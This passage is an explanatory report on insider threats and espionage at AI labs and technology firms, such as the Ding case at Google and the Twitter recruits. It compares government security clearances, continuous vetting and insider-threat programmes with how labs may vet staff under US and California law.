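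Google had monitoring that might have caught Ding. According to the indictment published by the Department of Justice, the company logged file transfers and combined door records with login locations in a database that both software and analysts checked for suspicious activity. A login from somewhere other than the location of the employee's last badge scan would raise an alert. Google also restricted network access for staff travelling to China. Prosecutors said Ding avoided immediate detection by copying text into the notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those.

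A tip about his activities in Beijing exposed Ding. Google's security staff received it on 29 December 2023, three days after he resigned, according to The Wire China. He had spoken at an investor conference there as Zhisuan's chief executive. Staff then checked surveillance footage, which showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google office on 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Google cut off Ding's access, locked his laptop and only then found the uploads in his network history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

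By then, about nineteen months had passed since the first upload. Google's logs were good enough to reconstruct the theft and became evidence, but they had not led anyone to stop it. If Ding had skipped the conference, or if nobody there had contacted Google, he might have left with everything he had taken.

Ding's lawyer argued at trial that the files were not trade secrets and that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. In January 2026, after an eleven-day trial, the jury convicted him on all fourteen counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

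### Why the espionage verdicts fell

Chhabria ruled before the trial that prosecutors could prove espionage without showing that a foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. They had to prove only what Ding intended or knew. Their best evidence was his application in late 2023 to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the schemes China uses to encourage skilled people to bring their expertise to the country. He wrote that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled organisations build a supercomputer and design chips.

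On 20 August 2026 Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were connected with the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in it. At most, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

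Much depends on whether wanting to profit from a government's policy counts as intending to benefit that government. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that a customer who buys a supercomputer benefits from it. But Ding's plans were vague, and he developed them after copying most of the material. Two lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), wrote in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent.

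The seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine differ. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000.

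In 2024 another federal judge in San Francisco acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker, of economic espionage and conspiracy, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*. An acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. An intelligence service may still have been involved, but neither case is a demonstrated example of state spying.

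### Saudi recruits at Twitter

The best-proved case of a government recruiting a technology company's employees dates from 2014 and 2015 and did not involve AI. Saudi officials cultivated Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. They gave him an expensive watch and at least $300,000, and he looked up private account details of critics of the kingdom. Prosecutors say that another employee, a Saudi engineer named Ali Alzabarah, looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts.

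The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about Alzabarah in late 2015. Twitter questioned him and put him on leave, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

In the Twitter case, prosecutors could show payments and particular searches that matched what the payer wanted. Nobody has publicly produced comparable evidence in the OpenAI or Google case. Saudi Arabia wanted the identities of its critics and had little use for Twitter's technology. Frontier labs now hold the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people, so a government might recruit a customer support employee who has never seen a model's weights.

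### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed new technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach that April, but the public didn't learn of it until The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

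The company did not inform the FBI because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but intelligence services often work through private hackers, and there was little chance of testing the company's view without an outside investigation. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI took the recording device to the FBI, and an arrest followed within ten days of the discovery.

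### Lawsuits between labs

Far more people leave AI companies for competitors than for foreign governments, and some take files with them. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former xAI employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left to join OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that xAI pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time but to no misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

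Lin wrote that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees", as Yurow reported, while the complaint gave no sign that two others had taken anything when they left. xAI filed an amended complaint in March, and Lin dismissed it in June without permission to try again. She held that asking an engineer about past projects and working out where in the company he would fit were "routine" parts of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

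The engineer was Xuechen Li, whom xAI has sued separately for allegedly taking trade secrets. According to NC Lawyers Weekly (2026), a court barred him from sharing xAI's technology with OpenAI, which says he never worked there. These disputes do not involve a foreign government. But the first signs of theft, an engineer about to leave and a large number of copied files, would look much the same to an investigator whether the theft was for a competitor or a state.

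### False identities and the Nvidia inquiry

In the filing for its share sale in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them, Constantin reported. The company also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on its employees.

Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warnings tend to be broad. The sentence about false identities is stronger evidence than most because Anthropic says this has already happened, and a company can be liable for a false statement to investors. But in the quoted passage Anthropic gives no number, names no country and does not establish that any impostor was hired. North Korea is an obvious suspect because US prosecutors have brought a series of cases over North Koreans who took remote technology jobs under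 stolen or borrowed identities, mostly to earn wages for their government. Such an applicant may want the salary more than the secrets, but would still have access if hired.

The Nvidia case remains uncertain. In November, Revell (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley is 'a center for espionage,' former FBI agent warns* that Nvidia's board was investigating whether an affair between chief executive Jensen Huang and an alleged Chinese spy had compromised company secrets. The inquiry was still open, and the report does not establish that the woman worked for Chinese intelligence or learned anything secret. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a separate case about chip smuggling.

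### Sorting the cases by motive

The table classifies each case by the motive that the public evidence best supports. "Unknown" covers cases where a state may well have been involved but nobody has shown that it was.

| Case | How it came to light | Best-supported motive | Evidence of a state's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter employees, 2014–15 | Warning from intelligence officials | State espionage | Proved at trial for one employee |
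| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Tip about a talk in Beijing | Commercial theft | Judge found it insufficient |
| Former xAI staff, 2025 | Departures to a competitor | Commercial, where anything was taken | None alleged |
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Not public | Unknown | OpenAI believed there was none |
| Alfozan at OpenAI, 2026 | Staff found the device | Unknown; not yet tried | Alleged contacts, no espionage charge |
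| False applicants to Anthropic | Not public | Unknown | No state named |
| Nvidia inquiry, 2026 | Not public | Unknown; nothing shown to be taken | Alleged only |

Only the Twitter case is clearly state espionage, and Twitter was not an AI lab. Ding's is the only proven theft of a frontier lab's secrets, and his motive was commercial as far as the court could tell. But his case also shows that commercial theft and state espionage can be hard to separate. He wanted to get rich and hoped the Chinese government's enthusiasm for AI would help him. A state that offers grants and status to returning engineers may obtain foreign technology without ordering anyone to take it.

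In the three cases with the best evidence, the first sign came from people: staff who looked behind a television, someone who knew about a conference talk, and intelligence officials who had their own source. Computer logs and cameras were most useful once investigators had something to look for.

### How common is it?

A few cases can prove that a kind of spying happens, but not how often. The spies companies catch are probably the careless ones. Ding appeared in public as the head of a competing company, and the owner of the bag at OpenAI had left his identification beside a recorder. A trained agent who memorised a training method and resigned on good terms a year later would leave almost no evidence.

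Companies and governments may also not report cases they know about. OpenAI kept the forum intrusion private for more than a year, and other companies have the same reasons to keep quiet, since customers and investors dislike news of a breach. Governments sometimes stay silent to protect the source that revealed a spy, or bring a lesser charge that they can prove without showing secret evidence in court. Court records therefore understate the number of cases.

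Public warnings, by contrast, are likely to overstate the threat. Strider's chief executive, who compared spying on technology companies with spying on countries, sells intelligence about such threats. Security consultants also gain from alarm, and officials who announce an arrest have policies to promote. The Justice Department's announcement of Alfozan's arrest included praise for President Trump's leadership in the "super intelligence race". A former CIA official, speaking anonymously, told CNBC that the case was "probably the tip of the iceberg" but gave no figure. People with a commercial interest may still be right, and some of them have seen classified evidence, but outsiders cannot check what they say.

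Estimating the number of spies from known cases requires knowing what share of spies get caught, and no public study measures that share for AI companies. Suppose the frontier labs had two confirmed cases. The true number would be around four if companies catch half of all spies, and around forty if they catch one in twenty. Even if the share were known, two cases would be too few for a reliable estimate.

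## How do intelligence agencies guard against their own insiders?

Former CIA and FBI officers who join frontier labs come from agencies that investigate applicants before giving them access to secrets, limit what employees can see, and keep checking on them until they leave. Employees remain bound to secrecy for life.

Take an engineer who applies for an NSA job that requires a Top Secret clearance. She is an American citizen, her husband's parents live in Taiwan, and she once fell behind on a loan after losing a job.

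### From the application form to the decision

The engineer starts by filling out a long form, usually the SF-86, which covers where she has lived and worked, her relatives, her foreign travel and foreign friends, and any debts, arrests or drug use. Deliberately lying on it is a federal crime, whereas an applicant who lies to a private employer normally risks only losing the job. The government is slowly replacing the SF-86 and two related forms with a single Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. Agencies collected only about 300 of the new forms in the spring quarter of 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform.

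Investigators check her answers against official records and interview her, her references and people who have lived or worked with her. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does this for most of the government. It makes 85 per cent of federal clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Some intelligence agencies run their own checks under the same national rules. A DCSA official said in June that the agency was trying to use AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a human, DiMolfetta reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026).

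DCSA's investigations have become much faster. In the summer of 2025, the quickest 90 per cent of investigations for high-risk posts, including those with Top Secret access, took 157 days on average. By the spring of 2026, they took 67 days. With the slowest tenth included, the average was 82 days, against a target of 45. About 80 per cent of people start work sooner, after a preliminary check of their forms, their fingerprints and the most revealing records, according to incomplete figures in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

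An official called an adjudicator then decides whether to trust the engineer with secrets. Adjudicators across the government apply the same thirteen guidelines. The Director of National Intelligence, who sets clearance policy as the Security Executive Agent, issued them in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers.

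Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that ease it. Relatives abroad count against the engineer if they create a "heightened risk" that someone could manipulate or pressure her. The adjudicator would consider what her parents-in-law do, whether their country is known for targeting Americans to get secrets, and how deep her ties to the United States are. The old loan matters less if she had trouble repaying it because she was unemployed and has since made an honest effort to repay.

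The adjudicator is supposed to judge the "whole person", weighing all this together and considering how serious and how recent each problem is. But one serious problem can be enough for a refusal, and the adjudicator must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Refusing to answer an investigator's questions normally ends the application. The adjudicator may not discriminate against the engineer because of her national origin or draw a negative conclusion merely because she has had counselling, and a second citizenship does not disqualify anyone by itself.

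Clearance decisions also consider conduct at private companies. The guideline on personal conduct mentions releasing an employer's proprietary information or breaking a written promise to an employer. A researcher who leaks a lab's methods could therefore have trouble getting a clearance years later, even if the lab never sues.

### Need-to-know and compartments

Even with a clearance, the engineer must sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that her work requires the information, before she can read classified material. Agencies put their most sensitive material in compartments. A security officer briefs her on a compartment before she joins it and removes her when her work there ends. A colleague with the same clearance may not know that the compartment exists.

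Limits on what each employee can see reduce what a spy can give away. They can also keep two analysts who each know part of an answer from putting it together. Agencies have therefore gone back and forth, usually sharing more after analysts fail to connect information and less after an insider gives secrets away.

### What she must report

Once she has her clearance, the engineer has to tell the agency about changes in her private life. The Security Executive Agent's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information* (Directive 3, 2017) requires people with higher levels of access to report more.

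| Who must report | Main things to report |
|---|---|
| Everyone with a clearance | Private foreign travel, normally for approval in advance; close or continuing ties with foreign nationals; any contact with a foreign intelligence service; worrying behaviour by cleared colleagues |
| Also, with Secret access | Foreign citizenship or passport; attempts at blackmail or at drawing out secrets; journalists who seek classified information; arrests; bankruptcy or debts more than 120 days overdue; treatment for alcohol or drugs |
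| Also, with Top Secret access | Foreign business, bank accounts or property; voting in a foreign election; windfalls of $10,000 or more; a foreign housemate for more than 30 days; a live-in partner; marriage |

An employee with a clearance must report relationships with foreigners that involve affection, obligation or intimacy, and contacts with them in which she exchanges personal information. She doesn't have to report a casual chat with a foreign tourist. The agency can refuse permission for a holiday if it considers the risk unacceptable, and she may lose her clearance if she goes anyway.

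The duty to report colleagues is the most intrusive safeguard. It covers heavy drinking, unexplained wealth, unwillingness to follow rules, and signs of mental illness that might affect someone's ability to keep secrets. Reporting can alert supervisors to a problem early, but it may also lead employees to hide their troubles from friends at work.

Recent cases suggest why agencies want to hear about new foreign contacts. In June 2026 American officials seized websites of fake consulting companies allegedly linked to China. DiMolfetta's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the companies had persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information. When an employee reports an unusually generous consulting offer, counterintelligence officers can compare it with offers made to other people.

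### Continuous vetting

Self-reporting depends on honesty, so agencies also run their own checks. They used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret access about every five years and those with Secret access about every ten, so they could miss an arrest or a bankruptcy in between. During the early 2020s they moved to continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check official records and alert a security officer when something changes. The officer may then ask for an explanation or open a new investigation.

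The change was still under way in 2026. In February DCSA (2026) extended Rap Back, an FBI service that sends a notice when a person's criminal record changes, to more employees of government contractors. In May DCSA told contractors that their cleared staff no longer needed periodic reinvestigations but must submit an updated form every five years, whatever their clearance level. It stopped offering the reinvestigations at the end of June, with a few exceptions.

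A former officer might describe this system to a lab as more finished than it is. All national security staff are in some form of continuous vetting, according to Performance Accountability Council figures in GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), but the council does not expect them to have the full version until fiscal year 2028. The council also reported that alerts waiting for detailed follow-up tripled in one quarter of 2026, from 9,000 to 27,000, and it rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor". GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) had already found serious problems with the reliability of clearance data. In July, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which sets the policy, announced a 30 per cent cut in staff (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026).

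### The insider-threat team

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of government documents to WikiLeaks. The leaks made insiders a central concern for officials, according to SC Magazine's *Obama issues insider threat guidance for govt agencies*. In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which requires every agency that uses classified networks to run an insider-threat programme. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contains the order and the policy that followed in 2012. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) lists 26 minimum standards for these programmes.

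Each programme centres on a small team that can see records that departments would otherwise keep separate. The personnel office supplies disciplinary, payroll and outside-work files. The security office supplies door records, travel and foreign-contact reports, financial disclosures and any polygraph results. Computer staff supply logs of network activity, printing and the use of removable drives.

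The team exists because one record seldom means much. If the engineer prints 300 pages on a Sunday, she may have a deadline. But if the team also sees that she has moved off the project, has new debts and did not report a trip abroad, it has a reason to ask questions. Each department would have seen only one of these facts.

The team first reviews the case and, if the concern remains, passes it to security or counterintelligence officers, the agency's inspector general or the police. A 1994 law known as Section 811 requires the agency to tell the FBI immediately when there are signs that classified information may have reached a foreign power. A private company has more discretion. OpenAI, for instance, chose not to report the 2023 intrusion into its staff forum.

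The order also limits these teams. They must consult lawyers and civil liberties officials, restrict access to the data they collect and keep a record of each case. They may not try to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. A lab that copies the central team would need to adopt comparable limits itself, because the order does not govern a company's monitoring of its own commercial work.

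Agencies were slow to carry this out. The task force developed further guidance in 2017 and 2018, and acknowledged in the accompanying questions and answers that many agencies were still working to meet the 2012 minimum standards. Labs that have only just begun to hire for this work will probably also need years to develop a mature programme, though they are much smaller than a government department.

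### Leaving the agency

When the engineer resigns, a security officer takes back her badge and documents, ends her access and reminds her of her continuing obligations. The nondisclosure agreement has no end date. She must usually submit any book or article that touches on her secret work for review before showing it to anyone else. Since 2022, a federal law has also restricted some former intelligence employees' work for foreign governments.

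When an employee leaves, a lab can collect her badge and enforce her confidentiality agreement, but it has much less control over where she works next. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. An engineer can therefore leave one San Francisco lab and start at another a few days later, still knowing methods she has promised not to use.

### What makes the government system work

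Five conditions support these safeguards: the power to refuse access with little right of appeal, criminal penalties, secret intelligence about foreign services, a workforce made up mostly of citizens, and staff who accepted the intrusion before they joined. A lab has some of these in part and lacks others.

Directives 3 and 4 also apply to contractors with clearances, so some lab employees, such as OpenAI's staff on classified projects, already work under the government's rules. But the government grants clearances for access to its own secrets. A company's model weights are not normally classified, so a lab can't have all its researchers cleared just to protect the weights.

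Agencies have great freedom to refuse access. Under *Executive Order 12968* (1995), someone who loses a clearance can generally get the reasons in writing, reply, and appeal to a panel that the agency head appoints, but the agency head can withhold any of those steps to protect classified information. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have rarely second-guessed clearance decisions since.

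That freedom can be abused, and people do challenge it. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in August that he would sue the Trump administration to get his clearance back (Associated Press, *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration to restore his security clearance*, 2026). An appeals court also upheld an order requiring the CIA to allow appeals by officers it had fired over diversity-related assignments (Law360, *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*). The government has asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*). That case concerns dismissals, which courts examine more readily than clearances.

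An AI lab has most of an agency's power over its insiders, and in one respect more. It can deny an employee access to a folder without giving reasons, and most private employers in the United States can dismiss people without a hearing. But a lab must obey employment law, and a researcher excluded because of relatives in China could sue for discrimination. Losing access at a lab also does less damage to an employee's career than losing a clearance, which shuts a person out of many agencies and contractors at once. A rival lab may be glad to hire someone the first lab distrusted.

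**Criminal penalties.** Under the Espionage Act, unlawfully disclosing national defence information can bring up to ten years in prison, and passing it to a foreign government can bring life in prison or death. Labs have to rely on trade-secret law, which carries the lower maximum sentences described earlier, and on a prosecutor willing to bring the case. Linwei Ding's sentence of just under a year may not deter an engineer who has a competitor's offer of millions.

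Labs have almost no access to secret intelligence. The 2012 standards give insider-threat teams access to the government's reporting on foreign intelligence services, so a team may know which front companies a service uses or even that the service has a source inside the agency. A lab sees only its own records and whatever officials choose to share. Twitter learned about one of its Saudi employees from a government warning, after he had looked up users' accounts. Hiring former officers doesn't give a lab this intelligence, because they lose access to current reports when they leave and aren't allowed to reveal the old ones.

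Executive Order 12968 limits clearances to US citizens, with narrow exceptions for foreigners with special expertise on particular projects. AI labs recruit researchers from all over the world, so they can't adopt this restriction. Rules on reporting foreign ties would also produce far more reports at a lab, where a researcher may have foreign flatmates and a foreign spouse, than at the NSA, where an employee may have one or two close foreign friends to declare. If nearly everyone reports foreign ties, the reports do little to help an investigator decide whom to look at.

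The financial warning signs also work badly at labs. A $10,000 windfall stands out on a government salary, but it would hardly show in the bank account of an engineer who has just sold several million dollars of company shares.

Agency employees know about the monitoring and consent to it in advance. The 2012 standards require every cleared employee to sign an acknowledgement that the agency may monitor their activity on its networks and use what it finds against them in a criminal case. People who find this intolerable mostly don't apply. The Performance Accountability Council admits that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting.

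A lab can get the same signature from new staff, and companies commonly tell employees that they monitor work computers. It is harder to start asking about marriages and holidays when researchers joined a company that resembled a university department. They can refuse and leave, and leaving will be easiest for the most valuable researchers.

Consent also requires employees to trust their employer to protect their answers. In September 2026, Sherman wrote in *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster* about hackers who had stolen data on thousands of FBI employees, including new hires and people in sensitive roles. If a lab collected its researchers' debts, affairs and family ties in one database, a foreign intelligence service would very much want to steal it.

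### Where a lab has the advantage

Labs have some advantages over many agencies, starting with their smaller size. The government must track millions of people with security clearances across departments with incompatible databases, while a lab has a few thousand employees and one chief executive who can order the personnel and security departments to share records.

A lab also does nearly all its work on computers it controls, so it can log almost every file opened, copied or sent. Agencies monitor their classified networks too, but they have old systems, paper documents and staff posted around the world. Logs alone did not stop Ding, so a lab still needs someone who knows what to look for. The lab can also use its own AI models to read far more of the logs than human investigators could.

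Above all, a lab knows which files matter most. Executive Order 13587 opens with a requirement that agencies share classified information "immediately with authorized users around the world", and that information is spread across vast numbers of documents. The weights of a lab's best models are only a handful of files, so the lab can keep them on a few machines and put its strictest controls there, without asking employees about their relatives.

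A lab can't lock up its training methods this way, so it has to rely more on judging people and limiting who knows what. Agencies have more experience with both, and they have legal powers that a company can't copy.

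## How do AI companies vet the people they employ?

AI companies disclose very little about how they vet staff. Constantin reported that Anthropic told the *Financial Times* it uses access controls, insider-risk monitoring and strict personnel vetting, but the company did not explain what "strict" means. The warnings in its share-sale filing about impostors and pressure on staff do not describe safeguards.

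OpenAI is no more specific about its vetting. Responding to claims that managers had put speed ahead of security, its spokeswoman Elana Widmann said in November that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. OpenAI's job advertisements carry a standard notice that it runs background checks on US applicants in line with California's laws on criminal records. The checks therefore probably cover criminal records, but the notice does not list what else the company looks at.

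Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels to set its security goals. A lab would have to run background checks on everyone to reach RAND's SL3, but the framework does not describe Google's own checks. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, all three companies also promised to invest in "insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights, without defining them.

None of the three companies publishes which records it examines, whether people with access to weights face deeper checks than salespeople, how often it rechecks staff, or how many candidates fail. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because an impostor could use the details to prepare. But outsiders also can't tell whether the vetting is more demanding than the routine criminal-record check that most large employers buy.

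*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the rules for the ASL-3 standard in Anthropic's published security policy. Anthropic aimed to stop attacks by ordinary employees but not by sophisticated insiders, whom its 2026 risk report still excludes. It promised to control only "basic insider risk", which the policy defined as the risk from insiders without access to the systems that process model weights. The policy therefore promised least about insiders with that access, whom a foreign service would most want to recruit.

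### What the European code asks for

The most concrete public commitment comes from the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

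Companies that sign must specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, and must include insiders. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, counts four requirements on insider threats. The first is background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the model's parameters (its weights). This covers the administrators who decide who gets access as well as researchers. The other three are training staff to recognise and report insider threats, confining models so that they can't copy themselves out, and checking training data for tampering.

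The code does not define a background check or set an interval for repeating one. A company could comply by confirming a degree and searching court records, neither of which would reveal that a foreign intelligence officer had approached the person. A company may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. In Europe, data protection law restricts what private employers may do with criminal records, so a company may check its London, Paris and San Francisco staff differently.

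### What security professionals recommend

Michael Evanoff, chief security officer of the camera company Verkada and a former US assistant secretary of state, wants companies with a role in national security to vet staff much more thoroughly. According to Huxiu, he recommends checking candidates' finances, social ties and social media and, where necessary, giving them a polygraph test. He also recommends reviewing employees' finances regularly after they are hired.

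The case for repeating checks after hiring is strong. As far as prosecutors showed, Linwei Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he discussed an outside post, so even a perfect investigation at hiring would have found nothing. But a later financial review would have had to detect his plans for a company before they made him any money, so asking about outside work might have worked better.

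Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organisation, the 2430 Group, helps companies resist economic espionage. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (Lyons, 2026), he said that a technology company has no way of knowing whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. He asked Congress to require counterintelligence assessments and foreign-influence background checks for every federal contractor and grant recipient, and to give technology companies federal authority to run such checks on employees.

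Evanoff and Lyons would apply demanding checks widely, while Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes matching the checks to the harm a person could do. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models, or test whether those models can help with weapons or hacking, would answer questions about their travel, business ties and contacts abroad. Only the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something like a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

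The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also sorts staff into five "sensitivity levels". At the lowest level, the company runs baseline checks and the employee signs an ordinary confidentiality agreement. At the top two levels, the company interviews the candidate and the candidate's references, and people at the fifth level face close monitoring and restrictions after they leave. Only people at the fifth level could enter the most protected rooms unescorted, and they could not work there alone.

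The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* would have companies repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, or sooner if monitoring turned up a problem. RAND wanted people with sensitive access screened every six months at SL3, two levels below SL5. Even if it checked everyone only every 18 months, a lab with 3,000 employees would have to redo about 2,000 checks a year.

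Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, which suggests that both companies have thought about graded vetting. Their contributions don't show that either company uses it, and the SL5 draft states that being acknowledged does not imply endorsement.

Executives may escape this vetting. Huxiu reports that a former head of security at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, said 90 per cent of companies ignore the risk that someone will get close to their executives. That figure is an impression and doesn't come from a survey. But a security department that works for the chief executive is in a poor position to ask about the chief executive's romantic relationships.

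### Background checks and the candidate's right to see them

Private employers in the United States may investigate applicants, but rarely in secret. When an employer buys a report on an applicant's credit, criminal record or reputation from an outside firm, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must provide a copy and a summary of the person's rights, so that the applicant can correct mistakes. Federal agencies, unlike companies, can skip that step in some national security investigations.

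California also has the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), which covers reports by outside firms on a person's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must describe the inquiry, get written consent and let the candidate request a copy of the report. A company that breaks the law can owe the person at least $10,000.

Lyons told the senators that ICRAA "in effect" prevents companies from running foreign-influence checks because, he said, a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. He asked Congress to override the law. His argument has some force where a report would reveal how investigators learned something. But ICRAA doesn't prohibit checks on foreign ties, and much of what a private firm could find, such as a directorship in a foreign company, comes from records the candidate already knows about. The law also doesn't require advance notice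 or consent when the employer suspects the person of wrongdoing.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies mainly to outside firms, so most of its rules do not apply when a lab's own employee searches news articles and company registers. This gives labs a reason to employ their own investigators. OpenAI's 2024 advertisement for an open-source investigator included checks on individuals. Labs that do their own checks must still give candidates copies of certain public records they gather, such as court judgments, unless the candidates waive that right. California's privacy law also lets job applicants ask large companies for much of the personal information held on them.

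### Credit, convictions and private accounts

California generally bars employers from using credit reports to make decisions about staff. The exceptions include managers, people who can transfer the company's money, and people with access to trade secrets. A job with access to unreleased weights almost certainly qualifies under the trade-secret exception, since the weights are valuable because they are secret and the lab protects that secrecy. Evanoff's financial checks are therefore lawful for such a job, though probably not for a receptionist. The employer must tell the person which exception it relies on.

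Employers can repeat the check, and federal law lets them ask once for permission that covers later reports. In California, however, lawyers commonly advise getting fresh consent each time. A lab that followed this advice and reviewed finances every year would have to ask every year, so employees would know when each review was coming.

Under the state's Fair Chance Act, most employers may not ask about convictions until they have made a conditional offer. If a lab then wants to withdraw the offer because of a conviction, it must consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the job. The candidate gets at least five business days to respond. Employers generally may not ask about an arrest that led to no conviction, unless the case is still pending. Background-check firms usually may not report convictions more than seven years old, so a lab could miss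 an old fraud conviction that a government investigator would find.

California employers may read applicants' public posts, but they may not ask for the passwords to applicants' personal accounts or make them open the accounts during an interview. The ban covers email and text messages as well as social media. An employer may ask an employee for such material if it reasonably believes the material is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. That exception could matter at OpenAI, where, according to Huxiu, security staff investigating a leak opened three researchers' personal phones before the company dismissed the researchers in October. The three deny leaking.

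Government investigators face a similar limit. They may examine the public posts of people applying for clearances, but federal policy forbids them to demand passwords. They differ from employers mainly in the other information available to them.

### Polygraphs

A lab cannot legally follow Evanoff's remaining suggestion, the polygraph, when hiring. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that an applicant take a lie-detector test. The ban also covers devices that claim to detect stress in a voice.

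Congress exempted government employers from the act, so the CIA and NSA can test applicants. Federal agencies may also test some contractors' employees who do defence or intelligence work, so the government might test an OpenAI engineer on a classified project. Certain security firms and drug companies may test some applicants, but frontier labs belong to neither group.

The exception most relevant to a lab lets a company ask an employee to take a test while it investigates a specific loss, such as one from theft or "unlawful industrial espionage". The employee must have had access to the property, and the company must reasonably suspect the employee and explain why in writing at least 48 hours before the test. It cannot dismiss the employee on the result alone.

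If a lab finds a recorder behind a television, the law doesn't let it give a polygraph test to everyone who works on that floor to see who reacts. It can ask the one engineer whom cameras repeatedly showed near the room to take the test, but the engineer can refuse, because California also forbids employers to make it a condition of keeping a job. A lab with enough evidence to ask may do better to call the FBI.

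### Why a lab can't get its staff cleared

A lab can't rely on government security clearances to vet all its staff, because neither an individual nor a company can simply apply for one. A government agency, or a contractor that already holds a clearance, must sponsor the company for a particular piece of work that requires classified information. The company must then be cleared itself, which includes a review of its foreign owners and investors, before it can put forward the employees who will do the work.

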